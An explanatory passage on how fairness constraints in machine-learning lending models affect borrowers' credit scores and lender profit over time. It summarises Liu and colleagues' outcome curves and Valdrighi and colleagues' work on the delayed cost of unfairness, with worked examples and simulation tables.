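Even when a constraint works as intended, the people it favours may not benefit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If $\rho(x)$ is the chance that someone with score $x$ repays, the expected change in their score after getting a loan is

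$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,\big(1-\rho(x)\big)$$

where $c_+$ is the gain from repaying and $c_-$, a negative number, is the effect of a default. The change in a group's average score is the sum of these changes over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. People who don't get a loan keep the same score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 70. On average, a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying then gains 26 points from taking a loan, one with a 60% chance gains 2, and one with a 40% chance loses 22.

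| Loans in A and B | Average change in A | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 40 (original) | +11.0 | +5.6 |
| 55 and 55 | +10.7 | +2.3 |
| 40 and 40 | +10.4 | +5.6 |
| 70 and 70 | +11.0 | −1.0 |

The rule that gives B the most loans is now the worst for B's credit scores. Of the 30 additional borrowers, 12 repay and 18 default. As the lender approves more of B, B's average score change rises until 40% have loans, then falls, becoming negative at about 65%. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve.

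Parity can provably cause this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is small. The lender picks the common approval rate that earns it the most, and a small group has little influence on that choice. With a loss of 1.2 units per default, the lender would choose a 40% approval rate if the two groups were the same size. If group B made up only 10% of applicants, the lender would choose 70%, and B's average score would fall.

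Equal opportunity can cause the same harm, and neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group. In this model, a lender with no fairness constraint can't lower a group's average score as long as it makes only loans that raise the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues consider this condition realistic because a bank loses the whole amount of an unpaid loan but earns only interest on a repaid one.

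A constraint can help when a cautious lender refuses people whose credit scores would be expected to rise if they got a loan, because a moderate increase in approvals would benefit them. Constraints also help in more cases when the lender underestimates a group's repayment rate. If the people in B who score 0.4 would actually repay 60% of the time, lending to them would raise their credit scores slightly.

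Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average credit score while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. The ELF algorithm of Weber and colleagues takes a related approach and trains the model under a limit on later harm. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate a model's delayed effect from later data and use the estimate to choose the next model. All these approaches need a reliable estimate of how a loan affects the borrower, and a credit score reflects only part of that effect. For example, someone who defaults after using a loan to pay for urgent medical care may still be glad to have had the loan.

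### The delayed cost of refusing people

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a similar model to ask when a fairer rule would also be better for the lender. They imagine a lender that chooses its rule by minimising

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{lender's loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

on past data. A higher $\lambda$ gives a fairer rule that looks more expensive. They then apply each rule, update people's scores, and measure loss and unfairness again when the same people return for another loan.

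Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It breaks even on average when it lends to an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. But if she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 90%, making that loan worth 0.4 units on average. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time and lose nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth about 0.33 units in future profit, which a lender looking only at past data would miss. Lending to people just below the break-even point also brings future profit that such a lender would miss, and a fairer rule would approve some of these people.

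The result depends on how unfairness is defined. One definition, which Valdrighi and colleagues call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is based only on the refusal rate of the worst-off group, so refusing more people in the other group does not reduce unfairness. Under this definition, if repaying raises scores at all, some fairer rule is better for the lender than the rule that ignores fairness, and is at least as fair as that rule once scores have changed. The other definition is based on the gap between groups. Using it can lead the lender to refuse good applicants in the advantaged group, and the benefit to the lender may disappear.

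The simulation of both versions used 500,000 applicants, based on US credit scores from 2003 for Black and white people. Borrowers lost 150 points for a default, and applicants lost 50 for a refusal. The table shows the results for the Rawlsian version. Every weight below the one in the second column was worse than a fairer alternative.

| Points gained by repaying | Lowest weight on fairness worth choosing | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
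|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

When the lender ignored fairness, its threshold was about 655 for Black applicants, and its threshold for white applicants didn't change. When the researchers used the gap between groups instead, with a gain of 75 points, the lender did best by ignoring fairness. The fairness rule raised the threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population, and the profit lost on them outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants.

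This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. A lender can profit from approving people slightly below its break-even point, but approving people far below it can lead to so many defaults that borrowers' scores fall overall. Both papers follow people through a single round of decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues also assume that borrowers return to the same lender. In a competitive market, a customer whose score has improved may take her next loan from another bank, and the first bank would have paid for an improvement that benefits its rival.

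In one simulation, accuracy improved because borrowers were worse off. Scores could never rise, and each default lowered them by 150 points. Giving more weight to fairness led to more loans, more defaults and lower scores for Black applicants, yet the lender's accuracy on returning applicants went up. A lender can't reliably predict whether someone with a 50% chance of repaying will default. If a default lowers that chance to 20%, the lender can refuse her and be right 80% of the time. When the researchers measured profit instead of accuracy, the improvement disappeared.
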